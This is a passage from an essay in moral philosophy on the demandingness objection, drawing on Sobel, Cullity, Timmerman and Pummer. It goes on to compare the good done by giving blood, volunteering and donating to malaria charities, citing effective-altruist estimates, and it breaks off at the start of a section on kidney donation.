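Murphy had argued in a footnote that a theory's demands include only the losses people suffer when others do what it requires. If a stranger is free not to help you, you credit him rather than the theory when he helps, so you shouldn't blame the theory for your loss when he doesn't. Sobel answered with a theory that matches ordinary morality except that everyone may do whatever they like to Joe. It requires nothing extra of Joe, but it would surely be hard on him. The example is less decisive than Sobel thought. Joe could complain that everyone else has a protection he lacks, and that people are attacking him, which most of us think is worse than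 failing to help him. Sally can't make either complaint about a rule that lets all healthy people keep their kidneys.

### Replies to Sobel

Sobel's *Understanding the Demandingness Objection* (2020) returned to the subject with a better case for the other side. Harriet Tubman escaped from slavery in Maryland and went back between 13 and 19 times to lead others out, although she had seizures from a head injury and there were rewards for her capture. She later served the Union army as a spy and a nurse, and died nearly penniless. She could probably have made one more journey. Sobel writes that a moral standard by which she was selfish for not doing so is "not suitable for human beings".

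Sobel still thought that anyone who presses the objection must say which costs count as especially demanding and explain why morality should give them priority, without assuming that consequentialism is false. The obvious candidate is the cost to a person of voluntarily doing what morality requires, but Sobel showed that this has odd implications. A theory that told people to seize each other's kidneys by force would be less demanding, in this sense, than one that told them to give their own. And if the cost of complying is how much worse off you are than if you had not complied, a society could make consequentialism less demanding by punishing everyone who stayed at home on Saturdays instead of volunteering.

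Fiona Woollard, who also defends people's ownership of their bodies and time, gives a reason to focus on the person who has to act. She holds that it should generally be reasonable to expect people to choose to do what morality requires. Joe has to decide whether to give up a kidney, so it matters whether he has good enough reason to do it. Sally's death is a terrible loss, but nobody expects her to choose it.

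Sobel's first answer to Woollard was that her reply needs a particular view of people's reasons, on which they lean heavily towards the person's own interests but not so heavily that they leave no room for morality. If we have strong reasons to relieve desperate need, it may be reasonable to expect Joe to give. His second answer returned to the patient who will die unless she steals a kidney. She will die if she obeys morality, yet Woollard would presumably still forbid the theft. Woollard can forbid it and also excuse Joe only if the reasons against causing harm are much stronger than the reasons against allowing it, and consequentialists reject that too.

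Brian McElwee's *Demandingness Objections in Ethics* defends the objection against Sobel and against the suspicion that it treats costs to the comfortable as more important than costs to the poor. *Unreasonably Difficult Demands* (Lin 2019) answers Sobel another way, by measuring how hard a duty is to carry out as well as what the person loses by it. This explains part of the kidney case, since Joe has to bring himself to walk into the hospital, while Sally doesn't have to bring herself to do anything.

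Sobel had considered difficulty in his earlier paper. He compared people who look only at what morality requires them to do to a taxpayer who rejects a tax code because the rates are high and ignores the services the taxes fund. The comparison works for people who expect to gain from the services, but Ruth is healthy and comfortably off, so she can be fairly sure that consequentialism would leave her worse off than ordinary morality does. Still, difficulty gives her no excuse on Saturday, because neither the blood session nor the extra shift is hard.

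*Responsibility and the Demands of Morality* (2015) calls costs a red herring and argues that if utilitarianism is too demanding, it is because it holds people responsible for too much. This is close to Williams's complaint about George the chemist, and it fits Sobel's conclusion that the size of the sacrifice is not the basic problem.

Sobel seems right about the logic, but he allows a more modest version of the objection. Someone who is sure that Joe may keep his kidney can treat that conviction as evidence of a fault in consequentialism, and then look for the fault. Which one they find matters a good deal to Ruth. If allowing harm is less serious than causing it, the loss to children without bed nets counts for less, but so does the loss to a patient without blood. The wage still does ten times as much good for the same sacrifice, so Ruth may have an excuse for reading the newspaper but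 not for giving blood rather than the wage. If the fault is that her morning belongs to her, or that she is not responsible for every child at risk of malaria, she may spend it at the church hall or at home.

### One envelope or many pounds

Tanyi illustrates the demandingness objection with two stories. In one, an envelope addressed to a reputable charity is on your desk, and a utilitarian tells you to give the charity all your money. In the other, you can spend a pound on chocolate or on helping to spare a child a crippling illness. The first story involves one huge demand, and it is easy to see why someone might refuse it. Nobody could say that about giving a single pound, but the demand will recur, because you will soon have another pound and another child will need it.

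Garrett Cullity, an Australian philosopher, has done most to work out what follows from the second story. In *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition* (2009), he points out that the problem does not depend on consequentialism. Anyone who accepts a duty to save a life when doing so requires almost no sacrifice faces it too, because well-off people can do something like that again and again.

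Cullity also argues that letting people give extra weight to their own interests doesn't help. Under Scheffler's formula, Ruth counts her own losses M times over. Suppose M is 30, and each time she agrees to a request she does 100 units of good and loses 2. Thirty times 2 is 60, which is less than 100, so she must agree every time. After 500 requests she has lost 1,000 units, but the formula still compares only the next 2 with the next 100.

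Adding everything up first makes no difference. Her 500 sacrifices together count as 30,000, less than the 50,000 of good they do, so she must make them all. With a fixed weight, she can stop only when she is so poor or tired that one more gift would cost her more than 3.3 units. The philosopher Brian Berkey distinguishes moderate principles from moderate demands. People may care more about their own projects than an impartial observer would and still owe far more than they are used to giving.

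### Counting each gift or counting them all

In *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004), Cullity distinguished two ways of deciding when someone has given enough. On the iterative approach, you treat each person in need as if they were the first, and ask only whether the next sacrifice is large enough by itself to justify refusing. On the aggregative approach, you also consider what you have already given.

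Cullity made a strong case for the iterative approach before he rejected it. Koltonski quotes the main step in *But I've Got My Own Life to Live*. A kind person's reason for helping a man who is about to die is that the man needs help, not that helping him would further the interests of people in general. Having helped somebody else does not make his need any smaller, so you owe "the thousand-and-first person" whatever you owed the first. Brand-Ballard, reviewing Cullity's book in *The Moral Demands of Affluence*, explains that Cullity thought the alternative treats all needy people as a single recipient who has already received a good deal.

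The iterative approach leads to what Cullity called the Extreme Demand. It requires you to keep giving time and money to aid agencies until there are no more lives to save, or until contributing your share to saving one more would itself be a large enough sacrifice to excuse you. Giving up a film, a book or a dinner out is never a large enough sacrifice. Cullity also rejected Murphy's idea of a fair share. He thought that if most people drop out, those who are left should form a new group and divide the remaining work, which brings each person's share back up to the Extreme Demand.

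Cullity's argument against the Extreme Demand begins with smaller favours. If a young musician on her way to an audition can't afford the subway, and you could easily pay her fare, you ought to. But nobody has a duty to help a person do something wrong just because that person wants to do it. You have no duty to mend a gangster's jammed gun because he wants to fire it. So if you ought to pay the musician's fare because she hopes for a career in music, it can't be wrong for her to pursue one. The Extreme Demand implies that it is wrong, since she could devote herself to saving lives instead. He concluded that the Extreme Demand would abolish ordinary duties of kindness that are as obvious as the duty to rescue, and that we should reject it unless someone can justify so large a change.

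Brand-Ballard was not persuaded, because the gangster's aim is wrong in itself, while the musician's is at worst less good than something else she could be doing. If the musician falls into a river, leaving her there will not make anyone more generous, so the life she hopes to lead still gives you a reason to pull her out. Brand-Ballard thinks it follows at most that you should save the more generous of two people if you can save only one. This seems a serious problem for Cullity, because his argument works only if "wrong" has the same effect in both cases.

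Koltonski has a different objection. He agrees that people are morally entitled to live their own lives, but thinks the duty to help may still be extreme because so many people are in desperate need. If it is, the institutions that leave the world in this state wrong the affluent as well as the poor. Koltonski takes seriously the feeling that something has gone wrong, but his argument does not show that Ruth may read the newspaper.

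Cullity's own view probably does give her one. It lets people pursue a good if it is important enough that others would have a duty to help them avoid losing it, and he thinks there could be such a duty to save someone from missing a flight. If the wind blew Ruth's newspaper over the fence, a neighbour who couldn't be bothered to hand it back would be slightly at fault. A volunteer who loves her soup kitchen has a stronger claim, since it would be quite unkind not to tell her that it had moved to another street. It is less clear that the test protects Ruth's visit to the church hall. If the blood session moved, a neighbour ought to tell her, but he might owe that to the patients rather than to her.

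In his chapter *Requirement* (2004), Cullity concludes that some personal spending is indefensible, and he describes the resulting view as "not puritanical, but still demanding".

### Ponds that never empty

Cullity imagined a "nightmare scenario" in which, everywhere he went, he met people whose lives he could save with little sacrifice. He found it plausible that he could spend his mornings saving them and his afternoons on a life of his own. Timmerman's *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown* (2015) uses a similar case to argue against Singer.

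Hackers are taking $200 every five minutes from the bank account of a woman called Lisa, and they will stop only when she comes to the bank in person. On her way she passes hundreds of shallow ponds, each with a drowning child whom nobody else will rescue. Each rescue takes her five minutes and so costs her $200. Once she goes into the bank, the remaining children will drown. The same thing happens every day for the rest of her life.

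On Singer's strong principle, Lisa may stop rescuing children only to keep things nearly as important as a child's life. She could perhaps rent a small flat and eat properly, but she could never go to the theatre. Timmerman thinks morality must let her go at least once in the next 80 years, which would make the principle false. Readers accept the principle because they agree about Singer's pond, but they imagine a rescue that happens to a person once. Timmerman argues that Lisa's daily situation is much closer to what well-off people face.

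Timmerman did not expect to convert committed consequentialists, who will say that Lisa must keep wading. But Singer had meant to start from what ordinary readers already believe, and most of them believe that Lisa may go to the theatre. *Save the children!* (Logins 2016), a reply to Timmerman, calls these common-sense intuitions "putative". Someone who distrusts any intuition about so strange a case cannot consistently rely on the intuition about Singer's single child. Singer can still say that his principle is plausible without the pond case, and Timmerman recognises that Singer trusts abstract principles more than reactions to particular cases.

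Sobel's question is also a problem for Timmerman, because the children in the ponds lose as much on the night Lisa goes to the theatre as on any other night. Timmerman shows that people would excuse her, but he does not explain why her costs should add up over the years while each child's loss counts only once. He also does not say how many children she must save. He suspects that it is a great many and that people in rich countries owe as much as she does, so Lisa's one evening out gives Ruth little comfort.

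### A stranger every minute

In *The Rules of Rescue*, Pummer (2023), an American philosopher at the University of St Andrews, describes a case called Frequent NearPlus, in which you can save one stranger's life every minute, at a cost to you of $3,000 each time. An hour of this costs $180,000, so someone with half a million dollars, including their house, would have nothing left in under three hours.

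Pummer separates two kinds of moral reason. Requiring reasons count towards making it wrong not to help. Permitting reasons count towards making it all right not to help, but they never make helping wrong. In the first minute, you have a very strong requiring reason to help, because a stranger will die if you don't. Losing $3,000 gives you only a weaker permitting reason not to, so you must help.

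The stranger in the hundredth minute would lose as much as the first and has done nothing to deserve less from you, so the requiring reason is as strong as ever. But your permitting reason is now stronger, because Pummer holds that it grows with the costs of helping over a whole lifetime, and you have already spent $297,000 on the other 99. At some point it matches the requiring reason, and then you may stop, although it would still be admirable to go on.

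This answers the difficulty that led Cullity to take the iterative approach so seriously. He could not see how your past help to others could affect your reason to help the next person. Pummer can agree that it doesn't, because on his view your past sacrifices strengthen the reason on the other side.

In terms of Scheffler's formula, M has to rise. Suppose it starts at 30 and goes up by 1 for every 10 units Ruth sacrifices over her life. After 100 requests at 2 units each, she has lost 200 units, so M is 50. Her next loss of 2 counts as 100, which equals the good at stake, so she may refuse. She would still have to agree to a request that did 1,000 units of good for the same sacrifice.

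If Ruth may refuse only once she has already given enough, she must accept the first 100 requests in a row and may turn down similar ones after that. A young woman who faced constant requests would have to spend her twenties doing nothing else. Pummer prefers to count Ruth's sacrifices over her whole life. She may then refuse today, as long as her sacrifices add up to enough by the end of her life, and she can spread them out to leave room for a career and a family.

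Planning to be generous at sixty is a poor excuse for turning a stranger away now. The person may die at forty or change his mind, and most people know that their distant good intentions are unreliable. A sensible version of Pummer's view would give future help less weight the less likely it is. Future help does nothing for a stranger who is dying now, but neither do the helper's past rescues, so this is not a reason to count past sacrifices and ignore future ones.

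### A direct debit and a regular blood donor

Suppose a man sets up a direct debit of £25 a month to a malaria charity. The day after the first payment, another child needs a bed net, and giving another £25 would hurt him no more than the first payment did. If he counts each gift separately, the direct debit doesn't excuse him from helping that child. If he counts the total, he is deciding how much of his lifetime income to give. The direct debit comes to £12,000 over forty years, which is 1 per cent of an income of £30,000 a year. It's hard to believe that Cullity or Pummer would call that enough.

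The Giving What We Can pledge is a tenth of income, which on the same earnings would be £120,000 over forty years. Giving What We Can reports that 11,164 people have taken it. After her first month, a new member has given only £250, but on Pummer's view she can already refuse other requests because she has committed herself to giving much more. If she cancels after a year, she loses that excuse, and some of her refusals during the year may turn out to have been wrong.

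The burden of giving blood, by contrast, stays small even when added up over a lifetime. A donor who gives three times a year from the age of 18 to 66 will go to 144 sessions, which at an hour each take six days in total. Because her body limits how often she can give, she never comes near the Extreme Demand, even if she treats each request as the first. On both methods, she should therefore keep giving. A man who has given thirty times has spent only thirty hours, so he can't reasonably say that he has done his share and can stop. By the same reasoning, his thirty hours do very little to excuse him from giving money. Someone who gives blood regularly all her life but never gives anything else will not have done enough.

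Cullity finds the same problem of costs adding up in Snelling's argument from free riding, even though that argument rests on fairness to other donors. Ruth benefits from the blood bank, but also from lifeboat crews, tidy parks, campaigns for better laws and the volunteers who run the local museum. Each of these causes could use an hour of her time, and if she owed an hour to every one, she would have no time left for herself.

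She therefore needs a reason to put the blood service ahead of the others, and Cullity suggests considering how important the common aim is and how far it depends on contributions of that kind. Blood donation ranks high on both, since some patients will die without blood and only donors can supply it. Picking up litter ranks lower on the second, since streets can stay clean without volunteers.

Lifetime totals are less useful for choosing between the church hall and the extra shift. Suppose Ruth will have done enough over her lifetime that she may stay at home. The shift is still no greater a sacrifice for her than the blood session, so a rising M does no more to justify giving blood instead than a fixed M did. Pummer also recognises permissions based on autonomy rather than on what she would lose, and one of these might allow her to give blood.

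## What an hour, a small gift or a unit of blood achieves, 2009 to 2026

The example of Ruth's Saturday has so far used invented values: 5 units of good for giving blood and 50 for sending an hour's wage to a malaria charity. From about 2009, effective altruists and the writers who influenced them tried to find real values. They started with volunteering, because economists already had an example of a lawyer whose volunteering was inefficient.

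### The lawyer at the soup kitchen

In *Money* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who founded the website LessWrong, retold the story of a lawyer who spends an hour serving at a soup kitchen. If the lawyer worked one more hour at his office and donated the fee, the kitchen could hire somebody for five hours. Yudkowsky argued that people who want to get something done should mostly do the work they are best at and use the proceeds to pay specialists. He saw a donation as representing all the skilled hours that went into earning it. He made an allowance for human weakness, saying the lawyer should spend an hour at the kitchen if he needs it to remind himself why he cares. But the lawyer should also donate the pay from some of his office hours, which would entitle him to volunteer.

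This argument assumes that the lawyer can sell the extra hour. In the comments on *Money*, readers objected that most jobs don't trade time for money an hour at a time. Salaried people often earn nothing by staying late, and a second job will rarely fit the odd gaps in which people volunteer. This objection seems right, and it limits the argument a good deal. A salaried teacher who spends a free Saturday at the soup kitchen gives up leisure, not money she could have sent to a malaria charity. Ruth is unusual because she can take a paid shift whenever she wants one. A maximiser can still tell the teacher to give some of the money she already has, but that gives her no reason to stop volunteering.

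*Donate Money, Not Time or Stuff*, a post on Jeff Kaufman's blog, quotes Yudkowsky's lawyer example and extends the argument to donated goods, which are often the wrong things or in the wrong place.

In *Doing Good Better* (2015), the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, argued that volunteers may leave a charity worse off, because they often lack training and take up managers' time. Some charities had told him that they took volunteers mainly because volunteers later gave money. He advised people to volunteer where they would place almost no burden on the organisation, for instance by writing good Wikipedia articles, or to treat volunteering as training for more useful work later.

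MacAskill's evidence was anecdotal and is of little use in judging a particular kitchen. Twelve bank employees who come for one afternoon need supervision, whereas a woman who has come every Saturday for ten years does not, and she probably trains the others. If the kitchen is short of volunteers, she may be worth more than the five hours of help the lawyer could hire, because it is hard to hire someone reliable for one morning a week.

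### Warm feelings and results

Yudkowsky published *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately* the day after *Money*. "Fuzzies" are the warm feelings people get from helping, and "utilons" are units of good done. He thought that people who try to get both from the same act end up with little of either.

He gave an example from a walk, when he noticed a station wagon in a driveway with its boot wide open and nobody near it, so he rang the bell and told the owner. He worked for a non-profit and wondered whether he could have used those sixty seconds to help more people. But he suspected that his altruism would fade if he got used to walking past other people's problems, and he found that being thanked restored his willpower better than listening to music did. He called it a "selfish good deed" and didn't feel guilty about it.

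He advised a new billionaire to find a student about to drop out for lack of money and give her $10,000 anonymously, for the warm feeling. To impress friends, the billionaire could give $100,000 to a fashionable prize and attend its press events. The rest should go, by cold calculation, to whichever charity did the most good per dollar, and should be at least twenty times what the billionaire spent on warm feelings. People with less money could get that feeling by volunteering at a soup kitchen or holding doors open for old ladies.

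Ruth can easily meet this rule and still give blood. If she gives three times a year, at an hour each time, and earns £15 an hour after tax, her time is worth £45. She should therefore give twenty times that, £900 a year, to an effective charity, which is 3 per cent of a £30,000 income. Yudkowsky's only argument for the figure of twenty was that 5 per cent seemed a reasonable overhead for staying altruistic.

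Yudkowsky's scheme allows modest acts because they maintain the helper. This has an odd result for a man who serves soup out of duty and gets no pleasure or renewed energy from it. Because he gains no fuzzies, Yudkowsky would presumably want him to go back to the office, while a colleague who loves the kitchen could stay. Scheffler's prerogative had the same bias, since it protected only the donor who would mind missing the blood session.

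In a newspaper article of December 2013, Peter Singer applied similar reasoning to generosity towards a single child. A month earlier, thousands of people in San Francisco had helped Miles Scott, a five-year-old with leukaemia, spend a day as "Batkid", fighting staged crimes around the city. The Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranged the day, spent an average of $7,500 on each wish. Singer estimated that spending the same sum on bed nets would save at least two or three children's lives. He added that Miles's parents, given the choice, would surely have preferred a cure to the day in costume. He thought people gave to the wish because one visible child moves them more than several unseen ones.

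The $7,500 would save fewer children now, probably one or two, but the comparison still holds for a donor deciding where to send it. It applies less well to the people who lined the streets, since most of them would be unlikely to have spent the afternoon earning money for nets instead.

Giving a few coins is harder to dismiss, because the person in need is present. In *A Case Study in Newtonian Ethics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an undergraduate describes meeting a beggar. The student falsely said there was no money to give, and the beggar replied that even coins would help. The student could see that he was in pain and that begging must have hurt his pride, but worried that giving him coins would leave less for a better charity. That worry makes sense only if the coins come out of a fixed charity budget. They could just as well come out of the money for tomorrow's coffee,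 and then helping the beggar would not reduce what the student gives to charity.

### A blood donation worth 80 pence

The best-known estimate for blood is *Blood Donation* (2017), another post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It grew out of a Facebook discussion that reversed its initial conclusion after comments by Gregory Lewis, a British doctor. The post accepts that many people would die if nobody gave blood, but enough people already do. Life-or-death transfusions are a minority, and hospitals almost always keep a reserve for them of O-negative blood, which nearly anyone can receive. So one more donation will usually go to a patient who would have lived anyway but will recover somewhat better with it.

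Nobody seemed to have measured how much better. The post uses the price that hospitals pay as a substitute, and a commenter finished the calculation:

1. A unit of red cells costs the health service about £120, so one more unit is presumably worth about £120 to it.
2. The health service will usually pay up to about £20,000 for a QALY. £120 divided by £20,000 is 0.006 QALY, or roughly two days of healthy life.
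3. The Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets, could gain a QALY for about £130. At that rate, 0.006 QALY costs 78 pence.

On these figures, Ruth would do as much good by staying at home and sending 80 pence to the malaria charity. If giving blood takes half an hour, she produces £1.60 of value an hour. The post had argued that doctors would have to be undervaluing blood a hundredfold for giving it to do as much good as donating for nets. The commenter thought tenfold was closer, because the donor mainly gives up time, and at ten times the value Ruth would produce £16 an hour, about an ordinary wage.

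Other commenters wanted to halve the result because they thought a donation yields only half a unit of red cells. That looks like a mistake, since blood services normally make one adult unit of red cells from each whole-blood donation, along with some plasma and often platelets.

The price is a doubtful guide to the value of Ruth's donation, because it pays for nurses, testing and delivery, which she doesn't provide. If hospitals pay £120 for a unit that does £120 worth of good, they break even, and the value Ruth adds is closer to the cost of replacing her with another donor. In a large randomised trial in Ohio, which offered donors gift cards worth $5 to $15, that cost was between $10 and $66 for each extra unit. This would make her donation worth even less than 80 pence.

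In a shortage, however, a unit may be worth far more to patients than the £120 price, because a blood service charges enough to cover its costs and, unlike a trader, does not raise its price when stocks fall. One commenter added that a country that relies on unpaid donors may be unable to buy as much blood as it would like, even in normal times.

### Why other estimates are higher

Two years earlier, a blogger looking for a group activity for local effective altruists had reached a very different figure. American patients who needed blood received 2.75 units each on average. If all of them would otherwise have died, each donation saved about a third of a life, equivalent to giving $1,667 to a top charity that saves a life for $5,000. That estimate was plainly too high, since some patients need blood repeatedly for years. So the blogger also calculated a low estimate from the Red Cross's statement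 that a car-crash victim can need 100 pints, which gave a hundredth of a life per donation, or $50.

Both figures are averages, but the blogger also applied them to one extra donation, because American hospitals threw away very little blood and the Red Cross worked hard to recruit donors. A reader pointed out that American agencies value a life at around $5 million, so even the low figure made an extra donation worth $50,000 to society. By that reasoning, a blood bank could justify a full-time salary for someone who recruited a single donor a year, but nobody spends anything like that.

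*Effectiveness of Giving Blood*, a 2022 forum post, repeated the averaging with different inputs. It assumes that a third of donations go to emergencies and that each emergency patient needs ten units to survive, so a donation saves a thirtieth of a life. A commenter replied that the British health service values a life at about £1 million and on these figures would pay £33,000 for one unit. Another commenter later made a more careful estimate under the 2017 post, guessing that a red-cell transfusion uses two or three units and saves a life less than 5 per cent of the time, and that red cells may provide half the benefit of a donation. This gave an average of about 0.02 lives per donation, with a lower marginal figure, "possibly much less". Without the half-unit mistake, the average would be about 0.04.

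| Estimate | One donation saves | Equivalent gift for malaria nets |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, if every patient would otherwise die | a third of a life | $1,667 |
| 2015, if a patient can need 100 units | a hundredth of a life | $50 |
| 2017, from the price of red cells | 0.006 QALY | 80 pence |
| 2022, from emergency use | a thirtieth of a life | $166 |
| Later comment on the 2017 post | under a fiftieth of a life | under $100 |

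Most of the gap arises because the high estimates measure the average value of a donation, while the 2017 estimate measures the value of one extra donation. The guess of 0.02 lives is a very loose upper limit, so it doesn't contradict the 2017 figure. At £1 million a life, it would make a unit worth £20,000, more than 150 times its price of £120. That price implies that an extra donation saves about one eight-thousandth of a life.

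Some effective altruists thought it unfair that each donor should get so little credit when donors together save so many people. They preferred Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, which gives each donor an equal share of every life that blood saves. One commenter showed why this is a poor way to choose where to give. Suppose you have $5,000 and must choose between two programmes. The first will save three lives, but another donor is almost certain to fund it. The second will save one life and has no other funder. A simple Shapley calculation favours the first, although your money makes a difference only to the second. Shapley values may well describe how much thanks donors deserve, but Ruth wants to know what will happen if she stays at home.

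### The sum with current figures

NHSBT, which collects blood in England, charged hospitals £133.19 for a unit of red cells in 2009/10 and £128.99 in 2018/19 (NHSBT, 2018), so £120 was a fair round figure for 2017. Adjusted for general inflation, the later price is roughly £175 today. In *The 2026 to 2027 pricing for components, transport and Diagnostic Services* (2026), NHSBT told hospitals to expect a rise of 2.5 per cent, which hardly affects the calculation.

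NICE (2026), which decides which medicines the health service should buy, has also raised the cost it accepts per QALY from £20,000 to £30,000 up to £25,000 to £35,000. Dividing £175 by each end of the new range gives 0.005 to 0.007 QALY, still about two days of healthy life.

The usual source for estimates of what malaria nets achieve is GiveWell, an American organisation that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, updated in September 2025, puts the cost of saving a life at $5,500 for the nets it funded between 2022 and 2024. The estimates for vitamin A supplements, malaria medicine and payments to parents who have their children vaccinated are $3,500 to $4,500. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes its largest grant so far, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which it expects to prevent 67,000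 deaths at about $4,100 each.

GiveWell makes the same correction for nets that the 2017 post made for blood. The Congolese grant will pay for 92 million nets, but GiveWell credits it with only about 46 million extra ones, mainly because the Global Fund, an international health funder, would otherwise have bought some of them and will now pay for delivery instead. Even so, about one life is saved for every 700 extra nets. Later gifts may also achieve less than earlier ones. In a hypothetical example from GiveWell (2021), a net programme saves lives at an average cost of about $6,700 each, but a donor who gives after the worst-hit areas have received nets pays $8,000 per life.

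If a child saved by a net goes on to have 50 healthy years, and a pound is worth $1.30, a QALY from nets costs between about £63 and £85. One blood donation then does as much good as a gift of 30 to 60 pence to buy nets, a somewhat smaller sum than in 2017.

If Ruth works her extra hour and sends £15, she buys 0.18 QALY or more, about thirty times what her blood would achieve in a normal week. Nets may do less good than GiveWell's best guess, since the middle half of its estimates for the Congolese grant runs from about a third of that figure to rather more than it. At a third, the wage would still do about ten times as much good as the blood, the same ratio as in Ruth's invented values.

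Dropping £2 into a collection tin for malaria nets takes Ruth a few seconds and buys more than a week of healthy life, about four times what her blood donation achieves. If the tin were for a local hospital that bought health at £25,000 per QALY, her £2 would buy about forty minutes. Most local tins are for things like the scout hut or the church roof, and QALYs are not a useful measure of what those gifts achieve.

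### When stocks run low

These figures apply to an ordinary week in a well-supplied country, and many weeks in 2025 and 2026 were not like that. England entered 2025 under an "amber alert", a formal warning that blood was short, issued after a cyber-attack on hospital laboratories. Hospitals that can't quickly match a patient's blood type use O negative, so that type runs short first. NHSBT's business plan for 2025/26 still described the alert as continuing.

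Hospitals helped to end the shortage by using less blood. According to NBTC's *RCPath Award* (2026), a notice from England's National Blood Transfusion Committee, a joint campaign with NHSBT cut blood use by 20 per cent and saved 12,000 units of O negative. It also led surgeons to make better use of tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding. The committee thinks care became safer, so the units that doctors stopped using can't have been helping patients very much. The cut fits a longer trend, as demand in England fell by a third between 2009/10 and 2018.

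More warnings followed elsewhere in 2026. In August the American Red Cross had less than a day's supply and limited deliveries of type O (Richardson, 2026, *Blood crisis hits national levels as Red Cross calls for help*). By October Ireland had under three days of RhD-negative blood (Lysaght, 2026, *Every donor plays a vital role*), and the transfusion service asked hospitals to use blood sparingly. In November the Scottish blood service, SNBTS, declared its own amber alert and urged donors to book appointments.

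Jamaica was much worse off. The Gleaner's *Blood shortage forces choices between patients, says NBTS chief* (2026) reports that blood stocks in July were half of what the country needed. Kamille West-Mitchell, who runs the national blood service, said that every day somebody who needed blood went without it. An extra unit there goes to a patient who would otherwise get none.

Ruth's wage gives a rough idea of how bad a shortage must be before giving blood becomes the better choice. Her £15 buys about 0.18 QALY through nets. An extra unit of blood would match that if it had about a one in a hundred chance of saving a patient with twenty healthy years ahead. In England in a normal month, the chance is far lower. In Jamaica in July 2026, it could easily have been higher than one in a hundred. A Jamaican donor who earned a third of Ruth's wage would need a chance of only about one in three hundred.

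Commenters on the 2022 post disagreed about whether donors can do more good by giving during shortages. One argued that everyone hears the same appeal, so if one donor stays at home, another will give instead. After the attacks of September 2001, so many New Yorkers gave blood that the city soon had too much. A German reader replied that German hospitals had postponed operations for lack of blood, that donated blood keeps for six weeks at most, and that there are only about seven possible replacements for every current donor.

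Both seem partly right. A dramatic appeal probably brings in more people than the service can use in a week, while a slow decline over the summer holidays or a winter flu season goes unnoticed. Regular donors are scarcest at those times, which is when the 2017 post recommends giving. Keeping an appointment in August is useful whether or not the donor has seen anything in the news.

Some donors are also harder to replace than others. NHSBT's plan set a target of 119,000 O-negative donors out of a total of about 825,000. It also expected to fall 44 per cent short of demand for the Ro subtype, which is more common among Black people and which doctors prefer for many patients with sickle cell disease. Those patients usually receive other compatible blood, often O negative, so the shortfall seldom leaves them without blood. But an Ro donation is useful all year round. The same may be true of plasma,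 which keeps longer than red cells but is in short supply worldwide, though nobody in the forum discussion could say how many QALYs a plasma donation produces.

### Reasons to give anyway

The commenter who worked out the 80 pence still thought that ordinary morality strongly supports giving blood for people who value their time at less than £20 an hour, provided the other figures are right. If the health service will pay £120 for something Ruth can supply in half an hour, it is in effect offering £240 an hour for her time. Anyone who values an hour at £16 and doesn't give is turning down a very good trade on society's behalf.

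The £240 figure is too high. Travelling to the church hall and resting afterwards take more than half an hour, and if Ruth only saves the service the cost of recruiting another donor, her hour may be worth £10 or £50. Donating is still worthwhile at that value for someone who has a free morning and doesn't mind needles, but much less so for a donor who feels weak for three days.

More importantly, the argument succeeds by dropping impartiality, as the commenter openly acknowledged. It values a British patient's health at what the British health service would pay for it, which is several hundred times what the same health costs in the Congo. Effective altruists' spending shows that they value their own health far above a stranger's, and ordinary morality extends some of that favour to the people around them. So the argument is a good answer to Ruth if she would otherwise spend the morning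 reading the newspaper. She can hardly say that her time is too valuable to spend on a patient in the next town if she isn't using it to earn money for the malaria charity. But if she would otherwise work the shift and donate her pay, the argument gives her no reason to give blood instead.

The same commenter argued that people will have less trust in utilitarians who are less helpful than their neighbours in the ways their communities care about, and will be less willing to cooperate with them. Even someone who cares only about results should therefore, on this argument, want effective altruists to give blood. Another commenter thought that giving blood or a kidney might show that the movement cares about people in its own country, but that the movement could use this example only if the donations were effective.

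This is a weak reason for Ruth to give blood herself, because few people know which of their neighbours are donors. NHSBT's donors make up only about one in seventy people in England, so a movement of a thousand members would match its neighbours if fourteen of them gave. Visible refusals, such as walking past the beggar or never taking a turn at the soup kitchen, probably do more harm to trust, as do published arguments. The commenter who compared the 2022 estimate with a price of £33,000 a unit added a note in 2024 saying that people were sharing the comment as advice not to give blood, and that many people should give. An effective altruist who worries about trust might do better to give blood quietly and be careful about publishing such calculations.

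A different commenter on the 2017 post put giving blood under "regular morals", comparing it to being good to your family, which also has little marginal impact but which people ought to do even if they donate a lot. This commenter thought effective altruists should guard against moral licensing, the habit of treating one good deed as permission to skip another. Someone objected that treating ordinary morality as a separate category lets people avoid comparing what they already do with something better.

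The objection has some force, and the commenter's answer conceded much of it. The commenter defined regular morals as the rules that make you a bad person if you break them, and did not count giving blood among them. The commenter had stopped giving after feeling light-headed for months. In a real conflict, the commenter would choose the act with more impact, as long as it did no harm. That leaves the advice to do small good things when they don't get in the way of larger ones, which a maximiser would agree with.

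The idea of a separate requirement is more convincing for the cases this commenter started from. Ruth's family can complain if she neglects them to earn money for nets, because she owes her care to them in particular. The owner of the car with the open boot would have a milder complaint against a neighbour who saw it and walked on. No particular patient can complain that Ruth didn't give blood at the church hall, so anyone who thinks she did wrong needs another reason, such as Snelling's argument that people who would accept blood should help to supply it.

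## Giving a kidney to a stranger, 2004 to 2026

Zell Kravinsky, a property investor from near Philadelphia, made this kind of calculation about his own kidney several years before effective altruism had a name. In July 2003, after giving away nearly all of his fortune of about $45 million, he gave a kidney to a woman he had never met. Ian Parker profiled him in the New Yorker in 2004. Kravinsky believed that about 1 donor in 4,000 dies from the operation, so he reasoned that keeping the kidney would mean valuing his life at 4,000 times a stranger's. His wife opposed the plan, and he went to the hospital without telling her.

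Singer wrote about Kravinsky in *The Most Good You Can Do*, his 2015 book on effective altruism, and about Chris Croy, a college student in Missouri. Croy's ethics class had read Singer's famine essay and Arthur's objection about kidneys. Croy could not find a good reason to keep both of his kidneys, and he gave one to a stranger.

Kravinsky's ratio includes the donor's risk of death but leaves out the weeks lost to recovery and the higher risk of kidney failure later on. It also rests on the assumption that the kidney saves a whole life, although dialysis can keep most patients alive for several years without a transplant.

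### What one kidney achieves

Thomas Kelly and Josh Morrison, in *Kidney donation is a reasonable choice for effective altruists*, tried to put better numbers on both sides. Both had given a kidney, Kelly in September 2014, and together they had founded a group that promotes living donation. Their estimate of the benefit runs as follows:

1. A patient in their early sixties lives about 14.0 years after a transplant. Counting each year at 84 per cent of full health gives 11.8 QALYs.
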